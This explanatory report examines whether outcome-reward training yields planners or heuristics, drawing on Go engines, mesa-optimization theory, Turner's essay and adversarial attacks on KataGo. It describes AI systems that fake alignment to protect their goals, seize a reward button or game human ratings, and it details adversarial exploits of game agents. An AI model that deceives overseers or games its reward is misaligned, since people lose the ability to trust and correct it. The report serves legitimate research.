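# Heuristics or planning? What the failures of superhuman reinforcement learning agents show

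## Outcome reward, planning and heuristics

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but it loses to amateur human players.

The result bears on a dispute about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts to score better. Some people in AI safety expect that scoring a system on the results of its actions will tend to produce one that predicts the results of possible actions, compares them and acts to bring about the ones that fit its goals. One would not expect such a system to lose to an opponent that a hobbyist can beat. Whether the defeat counts against the expectation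 depends a good deal on what the training does and where in a Go program the planning happens.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent may capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group (diagonal contact does not count). An empty intersection next to any stone of a group is a liberty of the whole group. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in the corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. Players may not recreate an earlier position, which stops them from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever.

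Most rule sets also forbid placing a stone where it would have no liberty, unless it captures something. This rule is the basis of what Go players call life and death. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and cannot legally fill either one first. Its owner can ignore any attack on it. A group that has no way to make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Many groups are neither alive nor dead, and whoever plays there first decides whether they live. Two groups can also live side by side without eyes, when neither player can attack without losing their own stones. A player who wrongly believes a large group is alive can lose the group and, as a result, the game.

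A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points its stones occupy plus the empty points that its stones alone surround. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computer play without this step. A dead stone that nobody has captured stays on the board and keeps the empty points around it from counting, unless it is inside territory that is provably safe. A player who is winning can therefore lose by passing too early.

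### What the training rewards

Outcome reward is a training signal that scores the final result and ignores the steps that led to it. In Go, the score might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a language model working on a mathematics problem, it might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of the reasoning. Training adjusts the policy, which here is a neural network that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each available action.

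The simplest way to train a policy on such a score is the policy gradient. An early version is REINFORCE, which *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) credits to a 1992 paper by Williams. The policy acts, the score comes in, and the network's parameters θ change by

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward and α is the step size. The gradient, ∇ log p(a | s), is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the log-probability of that action rises fastest.

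A minimal example has one situation, two actions and one adjustable number, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If both logits are zero, each action has a probability of 0.50. Suppose the policy picks the first action, the reward is 1 and α is 0.2. The gradient for the first action's logit is 1 minus that action's probability, or 0.5. The gradient for the second action's logit is the negative of that action's probability, or −0.5. The first logit rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1. This raises the first action's probability from 0.50 to about 0.55, and picking it again with the same reward would raise it to about 0.59.

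A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. A return of −1 would have produced the same step in the opposite direction, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains in its account of REINFORCE. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh add a refinement found in most practical versions, which subtract a baseline, the average reward so far, from R. A course text from McGill University (2022) explains that a reward above this average then makes the chosen action more likely and the other actions less likely, while a reward below it does the opposite.

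The formula does not take into account how the network arrived at its action. If a move led to a win, the step strengthens the weights that produced it, whether they worked out consequences three moves ahead or crudely matched a familiar pattern. According to slides from the University of Toronto, which consider whole sequences of actions, the gradient raises the probability of paths with positive rewards and "does NOT try to change the paths themselves". If the policy never tries an action, that action's probability changes only as a by-product of rewards for other actions, regardless of how good the untried action would have been. The Edinburgh slides include an exercise on the extreme case, a policy that starts out giving one action a probability of 1. Under the rule above, the logits stay where they are however poor the action is, because 1 minus 1 is zero.

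The method is also "model-free", meaning it does not need a model of the environment that predicts what an action will lead to. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, shows that the environment drops out of the calculation because it does not depend on the policy's parameters, so its gradient with respect to them is zero.

Training on outcomes takes consequences into account, but the finished policy can arrive at suitable action probabilities without representing any consequence itself. OpenAI writes that "Agents should really only reinforce actions on the basis of their consequences," and the chapter improves the basic formula by counting only the rewards that arrive after an action. This improvement changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end of a game. Every move of a won game, including the blunders, then gets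 the same weight. The training process separates good moves from bad ones only on average over a great many games, because the expected update weights each action by the return that tends to follow it.

Predictive pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, looks quite different from outcome reward but uses nearly the same arithmetic. The model reads existing text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The update then raises the log-probability of the token that comes next in the text. With two possible tokens and the numbers above, the logits again move by +0.1 and −0.1. In pretraining, a human writer has usually chosen the token, and it gets full weight regardless of the passage's quality. Under outcome reward, the token comes from the model's own attempt, and its weight depends on the result of that attempt.

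A policy trained on outcome reward therefore keeps changing its own training data. In a game, a stronger player reaches different positions from a weaker one and learns from those. A normal loss function measures performance on a fixed dataset, whereas OpenAI warns practitioners that the policy-gradient "loss" is valid only for data drawn from the current policy, and that a fall in it does not guarantee better results.

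### Heuristics and planners

Here, a heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of a situation to an action or a judgement without working out consequences, and that works in most training cases. A consequentialist planner chooses actions by representing their likely results and comparing them against an end that it pursues. It needs both the representation and the end, so neither a weather model, which represents results but pursues no end, nor a thermostat, which holds a room near a set temperature without representing the future, is a planner.

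In Go, the rule "if an enemy stone has one liberty left, capture it" is good advice in an ordinary position. A planner that reads a few moves ahead will make the same capture, so an observer who saw only that move could not tell which of the two had made it. But sometimes the opponent has offered the stone as bait. The capturing stone then joins its neighbours in a group whose only liberty is the point that the captured stone has just left. The opponent plays back on that point and takes the whole group, a tactic called a snapback. An agent following the rule falls for this every time, while a planner that looks two moves ahead finds the recapture and plays elsewhere.

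How an agent plays a single snapback is weak evidence of whether it plans or follows rules. Someone could extend the rule to "capture, unless the capturing group would be left with one liberty", which handles snapbacks with very little calculation. With enough training, a network could learn thousands of such exceptions and match a planner on almost every position it is likely to meet. The two would differ mainly in kinds of positions that training never covered. Planners also fail if they stop looking one move too soon or misjudge the position in which they stop.

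Pure cases are rare. The two definitions mark the ends of a range, and many successful systems, including traditional chess engines, fall somewhere between them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a champion engine of the time, scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish combined this heuristic with a search through about 70 million positions a second. Its programmers considered the weighted sum reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so they had a special search play out the captures before applying it. Planning thus compensated for a known weakness of the heuristic, and the heuristic made it unnecessary to search every line to the end of the game.

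According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, nobody managed to write heuristics that worked for Go, so programs had to learn about the game, at first from databases of games and later by playing against themselves.

### How AlphaZero-style programs learn

KataGo follows, with some additions, a method that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published under the name AlphaZero. An AlphaZero-style program combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a board position as input. Its policy head gives a probability for each move, and its value head gives a single number estimating how the game will end. The search program is ordinary code that people wrote, and it uses the network's outputs.

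The search technique is Monte Carlo tree search. It begins with the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To decide where to grow next, it walks down the tree and at each of its own turns takes the move with the highest value of

V + k × p × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move, and p is the policy head's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined beyond the current one, n is the number reached through this move, and k is a constant. The first term steers the search towards moves that have led to good results so far. The second steers it towards moves that the policy head rates as probable but the search has explored little. On the opponent's turns, the program looks for the moves that are worst for itself. When the walk reaches a new position, the value head estimates its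 value, unless the game is over, in which case the program uses the actual result. The amount of search is the number of such visits per move, and at the end the program favours the move it visited most.

Suppose the policy head gives move A a probability of 0.70 and move B 0.30, but the continuations of A turn out to win 30% of the time on average and those of B 60%. With k equal to 1, a search of 100 visits will visit A about 20 times and B about 80 times, reversing the policy head's ranking of the two moves.

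These visit counts then become the network's lesson. AlphaZero starts from random parameters and plays both sides of every game, with the search choosing the moves, a procedure known as self-play. The end of the game fixes the outcome z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. For each position along the way, training then reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value head's estimate v towards the real outcome. The second pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards π, the share of visits the search gave each move. The third keeps the parameters small. In the example, the policy head gave A 0.70 and the search gave it 0.20. With a step size of 0.2, A's logit falls by 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.1, B's rises by 0.1, and the probability of A drops from 0.70 to about 0.66. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, and the cycle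 repeats.

Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 steps. In Go, the program passed AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind system, after eight hours. After training, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of its direct predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days.

AlphaZero's policy head is trained to imitate a search, which distinguishes the method from model-free policy gradient, though loose talk of "RL agents" can obscure the difference. The update that moved A from 0.70 to 0.66 contained no win or loss. Outcomes affect the policy head only indirectly, through the finished games inside the search and the value head that guides the rest of the search. AlphaZero also has a perfect model of its environment, since the rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019),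 which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, also distinguishes AlphaZero from model-free methods. It describes AlphaZero's method as "search-based policy iteration" and reports that model-free methods were then far from the state of the art in games that call for precise look-ahead, such as chess and Go.

### Planning in the program and planning in the weights

A full AlphaZero-style program clearly plans. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with tree search, defines planning as simulating experience with a model, and counts Monte Carlo tree search as planning at decision time. An AlphaZero-style program simulates continuations, values them by their expected result and plays accordingly, which comes close to the definition of a consequentialist planner above.

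But engineers wrote KataGo's search loop before the first training game, and it would run the same way on the useless outputs of an untrained network. The planning in KataGo is therefore no evidence that outcome reward gives rise to planners. MuZero's network also learns its own model of the game, which takes the place of the programmed rules, but the search through that model is still hand-written code.

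Training could have produced planning inside the weights, so that the network takes future moves into account when computing its outputs. AlphaZero-style training seems fairly favourable to this, since the policy head has to match the choices of a real planner. It could do so by learning to look ahead, or by learning a very large number of heuristics for which moves a search usually selects in similar positions. The loss is the same for both if they produce the same probabilities.

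One way to see what the network can do by itself is to turn off the search and let the policy head play alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network at the time played without search at about the level of a top-100 European player, and elsewhere in the paper they call it competitive with top professionals. The network does get some help from inputs designed by KataGo's programmers. One of these is a map of the stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder, a long forced chase across the board, so the network is given the answer to one kind of look-ahead problem. Most of its strength without search must still come from the weights, but we can't tell from playing strength alone how much of it is look-ahead and how much is a very large store of learned heuristics.

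## Why outcome reward was expected to produce planners

The policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computation preceded a reward, so nothing in the formula itself favours planning. People who expect it to produce planners rely on a further claim: once tasks get hard enough, planning earns more reward than the alternatives. Several texts from 2019 to 2025 make parts of this case. Put together, the argument goes like this:

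1. Outcome reward scores results and leaves the method free.
2. On varied and long tasks, fixed rules stop being good enough.
3. A system that models the consequences of its actions scores higher across such tasks.
4. Training on outcome reward therefore favours such a system.
5. Training on text prediction applies the same pressure less directly.

### Varied tasks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimizer". If it searches through plans and scores them by their predicted results, it is a consequentialist planner.

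On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so, because the cap's designer did the searching. Outcome reward measures only what a network achieves, so a network can score well whether or not it does any search of its own.

Some tasks don't need a planner. Tic-tac-toe, for example, can be played perfectly with simple rules. For many systems of the time, Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Go, chess and shogi were exceptions, and the best programs for them searched during play. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network that learned to play chess well without an attached search program would plausibly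 have to learn something like a tree search internally. KataGo's network, which plays at a strong human level with its search turned off, is close to this case, although it learned by imitating a search.

They explain the exceptions by the variety of positions in these games, and support the explanation with a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. The model measures selection in bits. One bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits narrow about a thousand candidates down to one. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. The rest goes into tuning fixed responses and has to be divided among the N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

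(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the authors assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose P is 100 bits and each bit of search takes ten bits of training to build. Putting everything into search then gives each kind of situation 10 bits, however many kinds there are. Pure tuning divides the 100 bits among them, so each kind gets 50 bits if there are two and a tenth of a bit if there are 1,000. The two approaches are equal at N = 10, and search gives more for any larger N.

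The paper acknowledges that its model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". For Go, the most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. Most positions in the middle of a Go game are new, but the rule that two eyes make a group safe applies to all of them, so an agent only has to learn it once. The more situations have in common, the further heuristics can go before search outperforms them.

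A second argument in the paper applies even when the training tasks vary little. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be simpler than the behaviour it generates. The route through a long maze is a long list of turns, whereas a procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, training on a single maze could produce a general maze solver.

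### Long tasks

Later writers applied the argument to systems that would do much of the work people do. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) describes what she considers the most straightforward way to build AI that could set off an explosion in research and development. Developers would use human feedback to train one large network on many kinds of challenging tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing and game play. This network would need far more varied rules than a Go program does.

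Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume a similar set-up. They describe a policy as "planning towards internally-represented goals" if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours, which is nearly the definition of a consequentialist planner. They expect such planning to become much more extensive because it often makes good use of limited data, and because people rely on it where early choices matter much later. They think developers will build networks capable of planning, and that training will push those networks to develop goals. They take no firm position on how far this had already happened, but they cite small-scale evidence, including a 2019 car-racing experiment by Freeman and colleagues in which networks learned to predict the outcomes of actions as a by-product of model-free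 reinforcement learning.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) bases his argument mainly on the length of the task. He argues that developers can make a lot of money by training models to do long tasks such as running a company. Influencing the world over long periods requires acting as a coherent agent with long-term goals, so enough reinforcement learning on such tasks is likely to create one. He also argues that most agents of this kind would pretend to share their developers' aims to protect their own, and that outcome reward would not correct them because their behaviour would score well. Early in 2024, he estimated a 20 to 25% chance of a catastrophe by this route, the highest of the three routes he considered.

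Hubinger also thought this process had barely started by late 2025, because developers had done little training on long-term goals in the real world. In his account, smaller amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character that the pretrained model could already play. No firm prediction about a model trained to answer mathematics problems therefore follows from his argument. The argument is also hard to apply to a Go program, because a game can last for hundreds of moves but nothing outside the board affects the result.

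### Whether training would find a planner

Training might never produce a planner, even if a planner would score higher, because gradient descent changes a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. Performance has to improve more or less continuously along some path from the starting network to the planner. Half of a search procedure may not improve performance at all, in which case reward would not strengthen that half while the other was missing.

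Training that penalises computation at run time favours heuristics worked out in advance, but a network can search more easily if it can store intermediate results and return to them. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back has such a memory, whereas a Go network that evaluates a position in a single pass does not. The paper leaves open how strongly realistic training methods select for planners. The fourth of the five premises is the least secure, because a planner can be the best solution to a task even if training is unlikely to reach it.

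### Why text prediction is different

A model that learns to predict text can pick up useful behaviour by copying people who have already considered the consequences. The online essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* describes this as a shortcut. A person moves a chair because they intend to sit on it, and a system that imitates the person can learn to move chairs without working out what chairs are for. The essay still calls consequentialism "the root of all capabilities", because the people being copied had to get their skills from somewhere. According to the essay, imitation should reach human level and a bit beyond, but should not produce far-superhuman abilities.

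Hubinger argued in a 2025 post that training purely on prediction should, even in the limit, produce "a predictor, not an agent". He had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe from pretraining alone at 5 to 10%, but lowered it to 1 to 5% after models grew much larger without becoming agents of this kind.

The contrast with outcome reward isn't clean, though. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues notes that people often act as optimizers, so predicting them may require a process similar to human judgement. A network that can model someone else's planning could probably use the same machinery to plan for itself. Human feedback also blurs the contrast. As *Where do you get your capabilities from?* points out, people who rated ChatGPT's answers judged whether its suggestions looked good without trying them out, so the reward depended on the raters' predictions rather than on the outcome.

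### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) criticises the related idea that a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will make reward its aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can. The AI later works out that the button produces the reward. Turner questions the expectation that it would then seize the button. Training strengthened the computations that were active when the AI earned its rewards, and those were about trash, so knowing what the button does gives the AI no motive to press it.

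Turner rejects the natural argument that, because training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it should produce agents that want reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that try to maximise it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

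All of this is consistent with trained agents being able to plan. The AI in Turner's essay decides against pressing the button because it foresees that this would make it stop putting trash away. It is reasoning about consequences, but its goal is a clean room instead of a reward. Hubinger and colleagues had already used a similar example, in which an agent trained in mazes with red doors learns to go to red things. In both texts, a planner's goal can differ from the reward used to train it.

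The essay also covers less than its title suggests. In a note from 2023, Turner limited it to model-free policy gradient methods, which leaves out AlphaZero-style training. He wrote in the original that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. In 2025 he conceded that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward from the start, and that training on human ratings might well reinforce them.

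### The replies

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, who had led early work on learning from human feedback, agreed that learned policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything. But he expected a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world to do better by choosing the actions it predicts will lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to favour the first approach. The second could do as well only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave human feedback as an example of a mismatch, since an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what will make the person give a high rating.

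Steven Byrnes defended a weaker version of the claim, that agents won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Early in training, completing the task and getting the reward usually happen together, so an agent could learn to pursue either or both. In the same thread, Ngo added that an agent could end up with a goal other than reward because it had not explored enough. He also thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed.

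Jacob Cannell questioned whether an agent would turn down a reward to stay as it is. He argued that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward itself, and will pursue that reward unless something else outweighs it. Turner replied that people noticed how vices reinforce themselves long before they knew the brain has reward circuitry.

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, thought it already contained the essay's basic point. Turner objected that the paper repeatedly calls reward functions "objectives", which he thought hides what reward does to a network. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology, because the paper's account of deceptive agents would make no sense if reward automatically became the agent's goal.

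The thread has little bearing on whether outcome reward produces planners, because most of the disagreement is about which goals a planner would have. The system Christiano describes, which picks the actions it predicts will lead to reward, is just as much a planner as one that looks ahead to keep a room clean.

### Shard theory and other dissent

In the reply to Christiano, Turner claims that early and midway through training, a very capable AI's policy would consist of "contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication", rather than a single line of reasoning about one clear objective running in every situation. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this view under the name shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where training reinforced it.

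The essay's example of a person eating pizza with friends shows how shards might form. The reward from a bite strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These include the forward-looking thought that it will be fun to see friends and a rule for lifting a slice within reach, which requires no foresight. The agent could end up with both, each triggered by its own circumstances. An AI built this way might carry out a careful plan to clear trash from a kitchen but ignore the same trash on a street.

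Shard theory allows that planning can pay off, but it does not predict that planning towards a single end will take over the whole system. This challenges the selection argument more directly than the point about reward does. The claim is also hard to test because Turner limits it to the early and middle stages of training, so anyone who finds a coherent agent can say that its training had gone past those stages.

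Another objection, raised in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is that people use "goal-directedness" for different things, and the kind that training favours may not be the kind that gives a system reasons to control everything around it. Arguments about existential risk ("x-risk") tend to need the second kind. A program could plan a delivery route by comparing the results of different roads and pursue no goal beyond the delivery. It would still count as a consequentialist planner, so evidence of planning alone does not establish the danger that worries Hubinger.

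In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) applies his doubts to language models. He finds too little evidence that future models will become an existential threat without someone prompting them towards large-scale tasks. He remains concerned about people who build agents on purpose, so here too he allows that AI systems could plan.

### Four tests and three hypotheses

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues warned that it would be hard to tell whether a network was a mesa-optimizer, because "optimizer" had no general and precise definition and researchers could see little of what happens inside a network. The four tests below don't resolve this. They are this report's own arrangement for comparing quite different kinds of evidence.

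1. Does competence hold in unfamiliar situations? This is where a planner and a large store of heuristics should differ most. Ngo and colleagues distinguish an agent that becomes incompetent in a new setting from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Only incompetence counts as a failure on this test.
2. Does more deliberation remove mistakes? Deliberation can mean more search visits in a Go program or a longer chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. If an error comes from not looking far enough ahead, looking further should correct it.
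3. Do representations of future outcomes drive choices? Finding information about a later move inside a network is not enough, because the network might not use it. Researchers need to alter the representation and see whether the choice changes in the way it should.
4. Does the system pursue the same end across contexts and repeated runs? Getting the same result every time proves little, as the bottle cap shows. The evidence is better when someone blocks the usual method and the system finds another way to the same end.

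A trained system might fit one of three hypotheses. A robust planner has a sound model of what its actions lead to and judges the results well in almost every situation. A planner with patchy learned judgement also compares consequences, but relies on learned estimates that are badly wrong in some kinds of situation. A pure heuristic system has only rules that link situations to actions, however many it has learned.

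| Test | Robust planner | Planner with patchy judgement | Pure heuristic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | Competence mostly holds | Competence fails where the learned estimates are wrong | Competence fails where the rules no longer fit |
| More deliberation | The few remaining mistakes become rarer | Some mistakes disappear, while others survive a great deal of deliberation | Little changes, because no consequences are being worked out |
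| Representations of future outcomes | They drive choices in most situations | They drive choices, but some are inaccurate or missing | They are absent or have no effect on choices |
| Same end across contexts and runs | The end stays the same and the methods adapt | The end stays the same, but success is uneven | The apparent end changes with the features of the situation |

Suppose a Go program encounters a snapback, the baited capture described earlier, in an unfamiliar shape. A robust planner avoids it, while a pure heuristic system with no exception for the shape takes the bait however long it runs. A planner that misjudges some positions may find the recapture but still take the bait because it wrongly evaluates its remaining stones as safe. More search can prevent this mistake if it reaches the point where those stones are captured.

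Knowing only that the program lost its group, one can't tell the patchy planner from the heuristic system. To tell them apart, one has to analyze the position again with more search or examine the network itself. Any improvement KataGo shows with more visits comes through its hand-written search, so evidence that training produced planning has to come from the network alone.

Shard theory does not fit neatly into any of the columns. An agent made of shards could plan well in one context, with representations of future outcomes driving its choices, and pursue a different end in the next, so it would pass the third test but fail the fourth.

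## Weak opponents that beat superhuman game players (2019 to 2023)

In April 2019, OpenAI invited the public to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, an agent that had just beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five heroes fight over a large map, and the first team to destroy the main building in the other's base wins. The agent learned through self-play with a policy-gradient method (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Its network chose about 20,000 actions per game, with no search program to check them. The agent was rewarded for things like collecting resources as well as for winning.

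OpenAI (2019) wrote beforehand that it had known its earlier one-against-one bot would be exploitable, but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. In a blog post after the championship match, Irpan (2019) fully expected someone to find a simple trick that the bot would struggle with.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 games it played against 3,193 teams over four days. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game, some before play had started, it lost about 1% of its games. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a winning approach could use it again. GamesBeat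 reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, but this figure overstates their strength because it excludes every team that never won.

Ten wins against an agent that beat nearly everyone else suggest it had a weakness that opponents could exploit repeatedly. But a very strong team could also win that often by playing well, so the streak doesn't show that a weak player could do the same.

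*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave clearer evidence from games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another team had already trained both by self-play. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker solely to beat it, using less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the runner. They called the new blocker an adversarial policy and the frozen runner its victim.

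The new blocker drops to the ground and lies there in a contorted position, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games, but beat the new blocker in 99%. The runner had therefore been losing because of how it reacted to seeing the new blocker, not because the body was in its way.

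Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so the adversary must have found particular positions that disrupted the runner's policy, rather than winning just by behaving strangely. Further training against the adversary protected the runner from it, but the researchers repeated the attack and found a new adversary that won by physically blocking the runner.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a similar idea in *Approximate Exploitability* to measure an agent's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than against a perfect player. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, so they trained an opponent against the agent and used its results as an estimate. One of the agents they tested was a copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero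 playing without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. They estimate that this AlphaZero was somewhere between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

### Why a stronger program seemed safe

The humanoid robots were not especially good at their games, and the copy of AlphaZero may not have been better than the best humans. There were good reasons to expect a strongly superhuman Go program to be much harder to exploit.

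In self-play, an agent always faces an opponent that benefits from its mistakes. Training should therefore expose exploits that are easy to find, and the agent should learn to stop them. Researchers have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proofs don't cover the approximate self-play that real programs use.

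Self-play can go wrong in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an agent may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again. But Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go have fewer such cycles as the players improve. If they are right, a very strong player should beat almost every weaker one.

A program that examines thousands of positions per move might also be expected to catch its network's worst errors, since unlimited search would produce perfect play. Go players had been using KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

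*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer posted on a forum after the attack, shows how strong this expectation could be. The writer had been "utterly certain" that these programs had a robust grasp of liberties and of live and dead groups, because Go has so few basic concepts.

### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues let their adversary make only legal moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. KataGo's network did not change throughout, as is normal for a released program.

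The adversary is trained in a similar way to KataGo, except that it plays against the victim rather than against itself. It learns only from its own turns, because if it also learned from the victim's turns, it would start to imitate the victim.

The search also had to change. An ordinary AlphaZero-style program uses its own network to choose its opponent's replies during search, which makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy. The adversary instead used KataGo's policy head to choose KataGo's moves in the search, so it could look for moves that KataGo in particular would answer badly, even if a sensible player would refute them at once.

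This model of KataGo is exact when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it searches. The researchers also built a version that runs a full KataGo search at every simulated KataGo turn. That version is more accurate but multiplies the computation required by KataGo's search budget, so they used the first version for most of their experiments.

The adversary started with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's best, needing about a fiftieth of the computation per position. Against the full program, it would have lost every game and learned little about winning. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against networks saved earlier in KataGo's training, and moved it on to a stronger version of KataGo whenever it won often enough.

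To show that the adversary had found a specific weakness in KataGo, the researchers wanted a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary strong players, and some of those players beat the adversary. A win over KataGo alone would not be enough, because training KataGo for longer would also produce a program that beats the current version.

### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Its training took 0.13% of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

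The adversary takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo have almost everything else, apart from some adversary stones scattered in KataGo's area. Human players would remove those dead stones before counting, but under the Tromp-Taylor rules they stay on the board, so most of KataGo's area doesn't count. KataGo passes without having captured them, the adversary passes in reply, and the adversary wins the count.

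Some people suspected that KataGo was only following human custom and had lost unfairly because of the rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on several rule sets, that they used the most common of these, and that they had switched off the program's options for human-like play. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

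The adversary's own value head estimated its chance of winning these games at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. A small network can learn to judge such positions, so KataGo's error doesn't reflect a limit on what neural networks can represent.

Avoiding this loss takes very little planning. A player has to consider passing, imagine the opponent passing too, and count the points. KataGo's network failed to do this without search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15%, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked. In this case more deliberation removed the mistake, but only through the hand-written search.

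The researchers then added a patch that prevents KataGo from passing while it has any legal move outside territory that is provably its own. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play, since the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure on the patched program, starting the adversary against a very early, weak KataGo network. Once the adversary had advanced to the strongest network, they increased the victim's search, eventually to 131,072 visits per move.

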